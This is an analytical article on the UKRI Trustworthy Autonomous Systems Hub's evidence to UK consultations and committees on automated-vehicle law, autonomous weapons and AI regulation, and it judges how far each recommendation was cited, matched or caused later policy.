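# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub's evidence to UK government and Parliament

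## What the hub was and how it gave evidence

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub was a British centre for research on autonomous systems, meaning machines and software that can act with little or no human supervision. The University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London ran it from September 2020 until 2024. Its director was Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton. The hub coordinated the wider TAS programme, which received £33 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research.

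Separate research teams, called nodes, each took one theme: trust, resilience, functionality, verifiability, security, or governance and regulation. In slides from March 2021, the TAS Hub (2021) listed its own funding as £11.7 million and each node's as £3 million, and counted more than 130 researchers at over 20 universities. The original plan, which Horizon Digital Economy Research announced in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, was for seven nodes, but later documents list six. A seventh node with the same funding would bring the total to almost exactly £33 million.

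The hub's stated aim was to help the UK develop socially beneficial systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Engineers and certifiers can check whether a system is safe and does what its makers promise, but the public decides whether to rely on it. Horizon Digital Economy Research cited genetically modified crops and fracking as cases where public opinion had dramatic effects on a whole industry. The hub also wanted the government's trust, so its plan included policy work from the start. Alongside research and training, it ran an "advocacy and engagement" programme whose tasks included helping to formulate policy.

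Mark Kleinman, professor of public policy at King's College London, led the policy strand. He had worked in the No. 10 Strategy Unit, the senior civil service and the offices of three London mayors. Justyna Lisinska, a policy research fellow at King's with some experience of the Cabinet Office, developed the strand's research and co-wrote several of its submissions. The University of Southampton contributed its Public Policy|Southampton unit, which helps academics answer calls for evidence from Parliament and government. Wassim Dbouk, a maritime policy researcher attached to that unit, also worked in the strand. By 2023 Joshua Krook, also at Southampton, was the contact for at least one response and the first author of another.

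### How consultations and committees work

A consultation begins when a department or public body publishes a set of questions with a deadline. Anyone may answer. Officials read the replies, and the government later publishes a summary with its decisions. The courts expect public bodies to consider replies conscientiously, but public bodies do not have to follow them. A call for evidence works the same way at an earlier stage, while officials are still gathering facts. A white paper sets out proposed government policy, often with consultation questions attached, and may or may not lead to a bill. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers in Parliament that chooses or receives a subject, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies to the recommendations within about two months and is free to reject them.

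Anyone can submit written evidence, and there is a lot of it. Oral evidence is scarcer because the committee picks the witnesses, so an invitation shows that members or their staff think a person is worth hearing. Members can also press a witness who avoids the question. Witnesses can correct errors of fact in the draft transcript and send further points in writing, as the chair explained in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 29 June. Neither kind of evidence binds the committee.

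### How the hub put a submission together

The hub's submissions named the academics who wrote them, usually with a few lines on each one's expertise. *A Response to Draft Online Safety Bill* (Ramchurn, Middleton and colleagues, 2021) had six authors: two computer scientists, the hub's deputy director Derek McAuley, a researcher on harmful content in social media, a law professor and Lisinska. They answered four of the committee's questions and ended each answer with a numbered recommendation. For two of the four, they also supplied the wording of a new sub-clause. A clerk can copy such wording into a report, and anyone can later compare it with the Act.

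Other teams were larger and more mixed. Ramchurn wrote *The future of connected and automated mobility in the UK* with Mohammad Reza Mousavi, who led the Verifiability node, and nine others. They included Kleinman and Lisinska, as well as a doctoral student working on vehicle risk and a specialist in how vibration affects passengers. The group answered eleven questions from a list of at least 22. It also had an interest in the answers. Asked about British strengths, it named the TAS programme as the largest of its kind in the world, and it listed sustained funding for large multidisciplinary projects among the country's needs. This was not improper, though an official would presumably allow for the group's interest.

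Researchers from the nodes were prominent in the 2023 responses. The TAS Hub's *AI Regulation Proposals* (2023) had authors from the Governance and Regulation node at Edinburgh and Sussex and the Resilience node at York, as well as Ramchurn. The TAS Hub's *Response to: AI Foundation Models* (2023) had a Bristol sociologist from the Functionality node among its authors, and Krook was its contact.

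### The submissions from 2021 to 2023

| Date | Body addressed | Subject | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Law Commission of England and Wales; Scottish Law Commission | Third consultation on a legal framework for automated vehicles | Hub |
| 2021 | Competition and Markets Authority | Algorithms, competition and consumer harm | Hub |
| 2021 | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy; Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Future of connected and automated mobility | Hub, a node and other researchers |
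| 16 September 2021 | Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill | Draft Online Safety Bill | Hub |
| 2021 | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | "Data: a new direction", on data protection reform | Hub |
| 2023 | UK government | "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" | Two nodes |
| 2023 | UK government | AI regulation white paper | Hub and nodes |
| 2023 | Competition and Markets Authority | Initial review of foundation models | Hub and nodes |
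| 2023 | Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Autonomous weapons (written evidence) | Christian Enemark, individually |
| 25 May 2023 | Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Autonomous weapons (oral evidence) | Ramchurn, as a Southampton professor |
| 29 June 2023 | Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Autonomous weapons (oral evidence) | Enemark, individually |
| 29 August 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Large language models | Hub |

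The University of Southampton's own list, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*, is shorter. It has four responses, all from 2021, and leaves out the evidence on the draft Online Safety Bill. Policy work also continued after 2023. *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), whose 25 authors included Ramchurn and Lisinska, responded to a United Nations interim report on governing AI.

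The weapons evidence is the easiest to miss, because neither witness appeared for the hub. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 25 May lists Ramchurn only as a professor at Southampton. Ramchurn did draw on the programme's research, telling peers that existing testing methods do not suit AI systems that work alongside people, because the methods cannot account for how unpredictable people are. Ramchurn gave the example of Watchkeeper, a British military drone programme, and said human error caused most of its crashes. Ramchurn also doubted that "meaningful human control", the usual safeguard in this debate, means much when a machine decides in a fraction of a second and its operator has grown tired or complacent. Lord Grocott asked whether the law needed new rules, and asked again after an answer about how widely countries differ. Ramchurn then said that rules on AI weapons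 would be very hard to police, because potentially anyone can build one.

Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, was more willing to draw lines. In written evidence, Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, recommended that the UK bring its unusually narrow definition of an autonomous system closer to those of the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The British definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", which on Enemark's reading would cover only some highly sophisticated AI of the future. The American one already applied to any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Enemark also wanted to reserve moral decisions for humans and to write a specific concept of meaningful human control into defence policy. He proposed five signs of such control:

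- It covers the critical functions of choosing and attacking targets.
- People can exercise it in time.
- It does not rest on excessive trust in the AI.
- It leaves someone who can fairly take the blame.
- The system's design has it built in.

### Who was speaking

Enemark told the committee that he was one of 30 co-investigators on the hub, and his written evidence also named a European research project on drone ethics. These statements disclosed his funding but did not make his recommendations the hub's. He and the hub's director differed in emphasis on the question of new rules.

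Onitiu, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) answered the government's proposals for regulating AI in *A response to the call for evidence*. They wrote on behalf of two nodes, Regulation and Functionality, which had their own grants and leaders. Any effect their response had would therefore count towards the TAS programme's influence, and only indirectly towards the hub's.

Evidence from academics associated with the hub has a weaker link to it still. The University of Southampton's page about the hub lists Dame Wendy Hall among the researchers. Hall had co-led a review of the AI industry for the government in 2017, three years before the hub existed, and ministers and committees had reasons to listen to her that were unrelated to the hub. Unless Hall said she was speaking for the hub, her advice was personal. Crediting it to the hub would make the hub look far more influential than its own submissions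 can show.

### Briefings and events

As well as answering other people's questions in submissions, the policy strand chose its own subjects for a series of policy landscape reviews edited by Kleinman. The series was to cover seven areas, and King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems* has four finished reviews, on the internet of things, healthcare, defence and vehicles.

Juljan Krause, a doctoral researcher at Southampton, wrote the defence review, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021). Krause described it as exploratory and based it on published documents, mostly reports from outside the academic journals. Krause found plenty of polling on what the public thinks of autonomous weapons, including a poll published in February 2021 in which 56 per cent of people in Britain opposed lethal ones. There was very little on what soldiers think. One exception was a survey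 of Australian officer cadets, who cared a lot about safety and accurate targeting but hardly at all about lower running costs, which officials like to advertise. Krause also noted that private companies now drive much of the innovation, so defence ministries must buy from firms that have never worked with them and sometimes do not want to.

In *Autonomous vehicles*, Lisinska (2021) reviewed land, sea and air vehicles and found far more government activity on cars than on drones or ships, and little thought in any of the three sectors about unintended effects on jobs and society. At the time, Britain was short of some 100,000 lorry drivers. In a short article published the same month as the review, *Are autonomous systems a solution to labour shortages in the logistics sector?*, Lisinska (2021) argued that automation would not help soon. Even with the engineering solved, driverless lorries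 would need new rules, new infrastructure and compatible law abroad. The government had a plan to retrain seafarers for autonomous ships but none for lorry drivers.

The hub's largest policy event of 2021 was *Trusting Machines?*, a conference held from 30 June to 2 July with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Clinicians, officers, lawyers and engineers compared healthcare with security, and a specialist on the staff of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee chaired one panel. According to the conference report by Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2021), Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu argued that people trust one another for ability, integrity and benevolence, but that integrity does not apply to machines. He concluded that trust in AI would have to rest on knowing what it can and cannot do. Marion Oswald, a lawyer at Northumbria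 University, warned police forces that a prediction can be accurate for a group and still give them little information about the individual they are dealing with.

In June 2022 the policy strand tried a smaller format, a "Policy Lab" where civil servants, manufacturers, academics and charities discussed whether self-driving vehicles would serve everyone. *Social inclusion & autonomous vehicles* (Lisinska, Malcolm and Kleinman, 2022) reported a conflict the participants could not resolve. Some disabled drivers need longer to take back control when the car signals them to, but a longer handover may itself cause an accident.

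### Three degrees of uptake

Claims that a recommendation was taken up vary in strength. The weakest is citation, where the body that received the submission mentions it in its report or summary of replies, which shows that somebody read it. A match is stronger, and means that a later decision agrees with what the hub had asked for. The strongest is cause, which means that the decision would have been different without the hub.

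It is hard to show that the hub's evidence caused a particular outcome, partly because so many others gave evidence too. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, counted over 230 pieces of written evidence and more than 50 witnesses on the draft Online Safety Bill. The weapons inquiry was smaller. Drone Wars UK counted 35 witnesses and nearly 70 written submissions in *Proceed with caution* (2023), but many of those contributors may still have made the same point as the hub.

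Ramchurn's main recommendation on weapons was to fund an authoritative body that would lead the discussion and work with the Ministry of Defence to inform the public about such systems. He made it in reply to Lord Browne, a committee member who had just proposed properly funded research on AI ethics, modelled on bioethics. If the committee had recommended such a body, the idea could have come from Browne rather than Ramchurn.

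Policy may also be changing for other reasons. Enemark asked for a definition closer to that of Britain's allies, and in June 2023 he told the committee that he could already see the government moving that way, which he attributed to pressure from those allies at the United Nations. The committee reported on 1 December 2023. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) followed in February and thanked everyone who gave evidence, but those general thanks don't show whose evidence had influence.

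A broad recommendation can match later policy without having influenced it. A panel at the RUSI conference preferred common principles to detailed rules for regulators, and the white paper of March 2023 was based on five such principles, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already published AI principles in 2019. The hub could also have had influence that no published document shows, for example if a civil servant changed their mind at the Policy Lab. Good evidence of influence would be a clause that only the hub had proposed and that later appeared in the policy text, or an official's statement that the hub had changed a decision.

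## Evidence on the law of self-driving vehicles

The hub was three months old when the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission opened their third consultation on self-driving vehicles, on 18 December 2020. The two Commissions are public bodies that review the law and recommend changes to it. In 2018, the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles had asked them to work out what rules these vehicles would need. The third consultation paper was more than 300 pages long and contained 58 questions, and responses were due by 18 March 2021.

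### What the Law Commissions proposed

British traffic law assumes that a person is driving. In the summary of their paper *Automated Vehicles* (2020), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed a sharp distinction between systems that help a driver and systems that replace one. With a driver assistance system, the person at the wheel must keep watching the road and takes the blame for a crash. Once a self-driving system is on, the same person may read emails or watch a film. The Commissions called this person the "user-in-charge", who must be fit and licensed to drive but could not be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge would keep other duties, such as insuring the car and making children wear seat belts.

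Responsibility for the driving would pass to a company, the self-driving entity, which submits the vehicle for approval and vouches for its safety. If a car broke the speed limit while driving itself, a regulator could warn that company, fine it or withdraw its authorisation. Vehicles that can travel with nobody in charge on board would need a licensed operator to supervise them remotely.

The user-in-charge's only remaining driving task would be to respond to a "transition demand", a signal to take back control. A June 2020 international regulation on cars that keep their own lane in slow motorway traffic gave drivers at least ten seconds to take over. If they did not, the car would stop gently in its lane with its hazard lights on. Insurers and safety researchers cited studies in which people needed between 15 and 40 seconds to become fully aware of the traffic around them. The Commissions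 declined to set a minimum time.

### How safe, and for whom

Ramchurn, McAuley and four colleagues wrote the hub's answer, *Response to the Law Commissions' Consultation Paper Automated Vehicle*. The six included a professor of law, a specialist in how people use vehicles and a doctoral student working on product liability for self-driving cars. They answered 50 of the 58 questions. Of those answers, 36 begin with "agreed" or "yes", many with nothing further, and only one begins with "no". The response is most interesting in the dozen or so places where they gave reasons or wanted something different.

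The Commissions offered a choice of three safety standards. A self-driving vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The first is more demanding than the third, because the average includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers. The hub chose the first and linked it to *Nettleship v Weston*, a 1971 case in which the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. It reasoned that pedestrians and other road users should not have to expect different levels of safety from automated cars and human drivers.

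The citation is slightly awkward because *Nettleship* is about negligence, which determines who pays compensation. The Commissions had based their second option on negligence, whereas "competent and careful" is the test that criminal courts use for careless and dangerous driving. Still, the case suits the hub's reasoning well enough, since the standard it sets does not depend on who is driving.

The hub also wanted transition demands to be accessible to deaf people. It pointed out that almost a million people in the UK are severely or profoundly deaf, and that giving important information through several senses at once helps every user. It singled out touch signals, such as a vibrating seat. The Commissions had already proposed combining visual, audio and touch signals, although the international regulation would apparently have accepted sound or touch alone.

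The hub's answer on equality was more distinctive. Public regulators already have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes, ages and disabilities, and the Commissions asked how a vehicle regulator might do this in practice. They gave the example of early airbags, which were designed around adult men and endangered smaller passengers. The hub proposed that the regulator carry out an equality impact assessment as part of each approval and let outsiders comment, as far as commercial confidentiality allowed. The most common suggestion from respondents was to require the company to address equality in its safety case. The hub's proposal would give the public more of a say but create more work for the regulator.

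### Policing the companies

The Commissions proposed that a regulator investigate traffic offences by self-driving vehicles, and that a specialist unit study the most serious collisions without assigning blame. The hub agreed and asked for investigations to routinely include near misses. A car that brakes too late for a cyclist has the same fault whether or not the cyclist swerves in time, and investigators can find it from the near miss before anyone is hurt. But the law firm Burges Salmon warned that investigating every reported incident could become unmanageable as the number of vehicles grew, and the hub did not suggest how to choose which ones to investigate.

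It also suggested considering fines linked to a company's turnover, as in data protection law. The Commissions had themselves noted that if a large manufacturer pays the same £130 fine as a human driver for stopping in a box junction, the manufacturer may find it cheaper to keep paying than to correct the software. They proposed to leave the size of fines to the regulator. One individual respondent wanted fines of 1 per cent of global revenue.

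Cybersecurity lay outside the Commissions' remit, though they asked whether the new safety regulator should deal with it. The hub pointed to a gap in the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on providers of essential services. In road transport, the regulations covered only road authorities, not the companies running self-driving services. The hub wanted the government to review whether to extend the regulations. It also said that an attacker could cut the link between a vehicle and its remote operator, and that it might be unfair to make the operator or the operator's insurer pay for the resulting crash.

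The hub's only "no" was to the Commissions' question about whether someone with a provisional licence could be a user-in-charge with an approved instructor beside them and dual controls in the car. The hub wanted the instructor to be the user-in-charge while the system drove, with the learner taking on a driver's legal obligations once the time allowed by a transition demand ran out. This is consistent with *Nettleship*, but it makes the learner fully responsible at what may be the hardest moment of the journey. Most respondents were content to let the learner be user-in-charge, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's interim summary of the replies, *Automated Vehicles* (2021).

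### Paying for a crash

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim, who need not prove that anyone was at fault, as the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* explained. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This works only if the car is insured. For ordinary cars, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the industry funds, pays the victims of uninsured drivers, but its agreements depend on a claim against the driver. The Law Commissions proposed closing this gap for self-driving cars but did not settle how. The hub proposed extending the Bureau's schemes or setting up an equivalent.

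Insurers would also need data from the car, and the hub and the Commissions disagreed about when companies should disclose it. The Commissions wanted the law to require companies to hand over whatever an insurer needed to decide a claim. Ramchurn and colleagues wanted disclosure to depend on the consent of the people who use the car rather than its owner. Cars record how they are driven without recording who is driving, but anyone with the data could work out which member of a household was driving and what their daily routine was. The policyholder would presumably receive a privacy notice and the other drivers would not.

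That is a real privacy problem, but requiring the user's consent is a poor way to solve it. The Commissions gave the example of a car that supposedly stopped for no reason, after which six people claimed for whiplash. An insurer would use the data to check whether the car had been there. If the user were among the claimants, a right to refuse would protect someone with a motive to hide the data. A legal duty to share the data, with strict limits on how insurers may use it, would address more of the hub's concern than a consent form.

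The hub had a better point about how long to keep the data. The Commissions suggested three years, the usual time limit for a personal injury claim, and noted that Germany had chosen six months. In England, the three years don't start until a child turns 18. An eight-year-old hit by a self-driving car could sue until 21, but the company could delete the record when the child was 11. The hub saw the same risk for people whose disability suspends the time limit. It did not propose a different period, and keeping everything for longer would be expensive because these vehicles produce huge amounts of data. Keeping only the records of known collisions would cost less, but the Commissions had warned that early systems might not detect a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

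### When driver and system share control

The hub's longest answer was on product liability, the law under which a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The Commissions had proposed that any review should cover product liability as a whole, not just for vehicles, partly because it was uncertain whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applied to software sent over the air. The hub agreed. It also complained that the Act's definition of a defect, which Parliament had left the courts to develop, was still unclear after some three decades, and it raised a further complaint about proof of causation.

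Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway in heavy rain and signals the driver to take over. Six seconds later, when the driver's hands are just back on the wheel, it hits a motorcyclist. The insurer pays the rider and then sues the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, so it must prove that the car had a defect that caused the crash. The insurer argues that the signal came too late, while the manufacturer argues that the driver panicked and braked too hard. The car's recorder may show when the signal began and when the system switched off, but it cannot show whether an earlier signal would have prevented the crash. If the court finds the two explanations equally likely, the insurer loses, because the claimant has the burden of proof.

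The hub feared that such uncertainty could make some claims impossible to prove, which might deter insurers and buyers from the technology. It expected the problem wherever a person and a system share the driving, including with driver assistance already on sale. The Commissions' distinction between driver and user-in-charge settles who is responsible under criminal law at each moment, but a crash during the handover can have causes in both the person's driving and the system's. The hub also agreed that the 2018 Act's rules on causation were adequate for the time being. The two answers are compatible because the 2018 Act governs the victim's claim against the insurer, while the 1987 Act governs the insurer's later claim against the producer.

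### The response on connected and automated mobility

Later in 2021 the hub answered a broader call for evidence on the industry and its place in the economy, issued by the business department and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. Ramchurn and Mousavi's group returned to liability but made few legal proposals. They wanted investment in new models of risk and liability, and doubted that private insurance of privately owned cars would remain the best arrangement. In the early years insurers would have little collision data for setting premiums, and each software update would change the cars. The group cited a Bank of England forecast that the motor insurance market could shrink by 21 per cent by 2040 if four in five new cars were then autonomous and such cars cut accidents by two thirds.

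The group was blunter about jobs, saying that the government had paid great attention to testing vehicles and much less to the people whose work they would change. Even if the economy gained jobs overall, the new ones might need different skills and appear in different places. The group therefore asked the government to make retraining and a plan for the transition an essential part of its policy.

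The response called for the state to set common standards for how vehicles communicate with each other and with the road, because manufacturers left to themselves would each try to build a monopoly, as had already happened with charging points for electric cars. This argument is better supported than most of the response because it explains why the market would not produce the standards unaided.

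The passage on the environment is the most balanced. Work at Southampton had found that coordinated vehicles can cut delays at junctions and so reduce emissions. But autonomous taxis that drive all day could use more energy, and people could travel more if travel became easier. Electric cars would not solve this, because extra traffic adds particle pollution whatever powers it. The group asked the government to add air quality to its aims and to make the policy fit its plans for walking, cycling and public transport. The group saw the most promise in shared electric vehicles that take commuters to a station or bus route.

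The response also said that terms such as "driverless" and "self-driving" confused insurers and legislators. It then illustrated the dangers of autonomous vehicles with fatal crashes of Teslas in Autopilot mode. Under the Law Commissions' definition, Autopilot is driver assistance, because the driver must keep watching the road. If specialists can confuse driver assistance with self-driving, buyers presumably can too.

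### From the 2022 report to the Act

The Commissions published their final report on 26 January 2022. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles*, they kept the roles of user-in-charge, self-driving entity and licensed operator, and recommended new offences for marketing driver assistance as self-driving. They also recommended a system for retaining data to help with civil claims. Vehicles would have to be at least as safe as human drivers.

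The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) analyses the consultation replies and was published with the report. It quotes the hub's sentence about other road users' expectations in support of the "competent and careful" standard, but its paraphrase omits *Nettleship*. Of the 89 respondents who addressed the question, 22 chose that standard, 24 preferred "safer than the average driver" and 38 wanted none of the three standards.

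The government adopted "competent and careful" as its ambition in August 2022. The House of Commons Transport Committee then examined self-driving vehicles, and in September 2023 it called the standard too weak and too vague. The hub is not in the committee's list of written evidence. The list does include Burkhard Schafer (SDV0030), who co-wrote one of the responses from the programme's nodes, but that does not make his evidence the hub's.

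The committee's criticism shows that the hub's argument was narrow. Common expectations are a reason for automated cars to behave predictably, but a predictable car can also be far safer than any human driver. Transport for London had asked for a standard safer than a competent and careful driver, with continual improvement after that. *Nettleship* is even less help in answering the charge of vagueness, which several respondents had also raised with the Commissions in 2021. Judges apply that case after a crash, once the facts are known, whereas a regulator has to decide beforehand whether to let thousands of identical cars on the road. The charge that the standard is "too weak" is more debatable, because the main alternative was the average driver.

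Parliament kept the standard in the Automated Vehicles Act. The Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024 and requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament* (2024) reported. The official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) describe it as implementing the Commissions' recommendations.

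The hub's position on safety was therefore both cited and matched, the first two of the three degrees of uptake. There is no sign that it caused the choice of standard. The standard was one of the Commissions' own options, and the international regulation on lane-keeping had used it in June 2020, before the hub existed. The Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3* records 117 replies in the third round, including the hub's. Its *Automated Vehicles* records 404 written responses and more than 350 meetings over the whole project.

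The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said that small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026, and that it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

The Law Commission of England and Wales added the wider review of product liability to its programme of work in 2025, four years after the hub had supported the idea. The hub's support is unlikely to explain the decision, because the Law Commissions had been urging a general review since their 2020 paper, and by 2025 the European Union had rewritten its own product liability rules to cover software.

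In the table, "existing proposal" means that the Commissions had suggested the idea before the hub endorsed it.

| The hub's position | Outcome | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | The Act sets this as the minimum | Cited and matched |
| Alerts that deaf people can use | Respondents overwhelmingly agreed | Existing proposal |
| Equality impact assessment by the regulator at approval | The most common suggestion from respondents was to use the company's safety case | None shown |
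| Routine investigation of near misses | The Commissions had already proposed collecting data on driving that could have led to harm | None shown |
| Fines linked to turnover | The Commissions had proposed leaving the amount to the regulator | None shown |
| Instructor, not learner, as user-in-charge | Most respondents disagreed | None shown |
| Wider cybersecurity duties | Outside the Commissions' remit | None shown |
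| Cover for victims of uninsured vehicles | The government and the Motor Insurers' Bureau were already in talks | Existing proposal |
| Users' consent before insurers receive data | The Commissions had proposed a legal duty to disclose | None shown |
| Concern that three years of data fails injured children | The 2022 report recommended a data retention system for civil claims | None shown |
| Review of all product liability law | The Law Commission took up a review in 2025 | Matched, but an existing proposal |
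| New liability models, retraining, common standards, and fit with public transport and air quality | The Act makes companies answerable for how their vehicles drive | Too general to trace |

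## The response to the 2023 AI regulation white paper

On 29 March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the government's AI white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right. The financial regulator would still oversee a bank's use of AI, and the health regulators a hospital's, even if both had bought the same model.

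A central team in government would watch for risks across the economy, check whether the system was working, support trials of new products and educate businesses and the public. The principles would have no legal force at first. The government expected to add a statutory duty for regulators to pay due regard to them "when parliamentary time allows", as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) noted.

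Two of the TAS programme's nodes had already responded to an earlier version of this plan, from July 2022. Onitiu and colleagues welcomed common principles, partly because they could cover general-purpose AI tools that no regulator was then dealing with. They illustrated their recommendations with AI-enabled medical devices, a good example because several public bodies share the work of regulation even in a strictly regulated field like medicine.

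Six of the ten people who wrote that response were also among the 14 who signed *AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023), the hub's answer to the white paper. The longest part of the answer was about foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. The rest was about how regulators should treat AI of every kind.

### Reasons, audits and complaints

The hub wanted much greater transparency where an automated decision directly affects someone's life or livelihood. Krook and colleagues argued that organisations should disclose which variables and considerations the algorithm took into account, because people cannot challenge a decision if they know only that AI was used.

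One of their cases was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients demands for money they did not owe. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. A letter explaining this calculation would have let many recipients spot the error.

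The hub's figures for the scheme are muddled. It valued the false debts at A$1.2 billion and the settlement at A$1.8 billion, and concluded that the scheme had cost much more than its supposed benefit. In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the false debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected some A$750 million. The settlement mostly consisted of refunding that money and cancelling the other debts, but it also included A$112 million in compensation. The government agreed to a further A$475 million in 2025. The hub's comparison fails because refunding or cancelling debts that people never owed is not the kind of loss it had in mind, but its argument for giving reasons does not depend on the comparison.

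The other case came from Rotterdam, where an algorithm that picked out welfare recipients for fraud investigations was biased against foreign nationals and people who could not speak Dutch. Accenture, the consultancy that built it, had said it aimed to uphold equality and diversity. The hub concluded that a commitment to ethical principles does not prevent bias and that outsiders must test and audit such systems. The city's Court of Audit warned of biased results in 2021 and the city stopped using the system that year, which supports the hub's conclusion. Individual explanations would have helped less than in Australia, because the bias shows up only when many people's results are compared. A woman who learns that her poor Dutch raised her score still doesn't know how the system treats thousands of others.

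Krook and colleagues similarly argued that people who want to challenge an AI system often have to rely on data protection rights, which means noticing the harm, finding a lawyer and taking on a larger opponent. People may not know that an employer is using algorithms to hire or manage them, and could not opt out if they did. The hub therefore wanted redress to depend less on individuals and more on continuous monitoring and independent assurance, in companies as well as public bodies.

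Robodebt complicates this argument. The Australian government conceded in November 2019 that the scheme's method was unlawful, after one recipient, Deanna Amato, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Her need for legal aid fits the hub's point that people with few resources struggle to bring such cases alone. But monitoring had not stopped the scheme in the years it had been running, and audits do not compensate anyone, so people would need both monitoring and the means to sue.

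British law has since moved only part of the way towards the hub's position on explanations. In its 2021 consultation on data protection, "Data: a new direction", which the hub answered, the government considered removing the special protection against important decisions made entirely by machine, but it later chose to loosen the rules instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make such decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. The hub had also wanted organisations to list the variables and considerations, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

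### A flexible duty and uneven treatment

The hub supported the statutory duty, with reservations. It said a duty would strengthen regulators' mandates but might make it harder for them to adapt as AI changed and affected each sector differently. The hub wanted any duty to have "a degree of flexibility and inbuilt exceptions", and suggested requiring regulators to review their approach periodically. Later in the response, it worried that regulators would interpret the principles differently and treat people in different sectors unequally.

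These two positions are in tension. Suppose a bank and a recruitment agency both use AI to reject applicants. The financial regulator might take transparency to require detailed reasons, while whoever oversees recruitment might accept a notice that AI was involved. Adding exceptions to the duty could make such differences more likely. A duty to have "due regard" is already flexible, since a regulator must consider the principles but may decide that something else matters more.

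The hub proposed that a lead regulator coordinate the others in each case. That would help when several regulators deal with the same product, but the bank and the agency are separate cases. A better solution would be a short list of minimum requirements for every sector, such as the hub's demand for reasons, with regulators free to decide the rest. Some differences between sectors would remain, and some of them would be justified, because a mistaken film recommendation matters less than a mistaken diagnosis.

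The hub also asked what would motivate regulators to follow the framework without a legal duty to do so. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) published the government's response to the consultation, also called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government left the principles without legal force, issued guidance on applying them and asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. A public deadline gives a regulator some reason to act, though a much weaker one than a legal duty. By December 2026 there was still no statutory duty.

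### Coordination and staff

To prevent contradictory guidance, the hub proposed that regulators issue joint documents and that the government expand the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's four members oversee competition, data protection, communications and financial services. The hub wanted to add every regulator relevant to AI, including those for equality and for medicines. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade body, had already suggested an expanded version of the forum to MPs in January 2023.

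The government adopted the aim of coordination but pursued it by other means. It set up the central team it had already planned, announced a steering committee of officials and regulators, and launched a business advice service run by the forum's four existing members.

On 22 May 2023, a month before the consultation closed, the hub held a workshop for regulators from several industries. The regulators consistently said they lacked technical experts on AI. The hub concluded that a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, would not work well unless regulators recruited such experts. It also suggested training existing staff and encouraging more contact with academics. Regulators have an obvious reason to say they are short of staff, and the hub gave no numbers. Still, the finding is easy to believe, because the government had admitted in the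 white paper that some regulators had limited access to AI expertise.

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills and tools. UKRI, which had funded the hub, committed to using its future AI research investments to support regulators' expertise. Both decisions match the hub's recommendations. But the government had identified the shortage two months before the workshop, and the Commons committee had also pressed it on the subject, so there is little reason to credit the hub with either. The committee later called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

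### Reporting harm and teaching ethics

One of the hub's more practical proposals was a reporting scheme for AI modelled on the Yellow Card, through which patients and doctors tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects. Many similar reports can reveal a dangerous drug even if a single report proves nothing. Krook and colleagues wanted the government or an independent body to run an easy-to-use national version for AI. This would address their criticism of individual complaints, because people could report a problem without proving it or hiring a lawyer.

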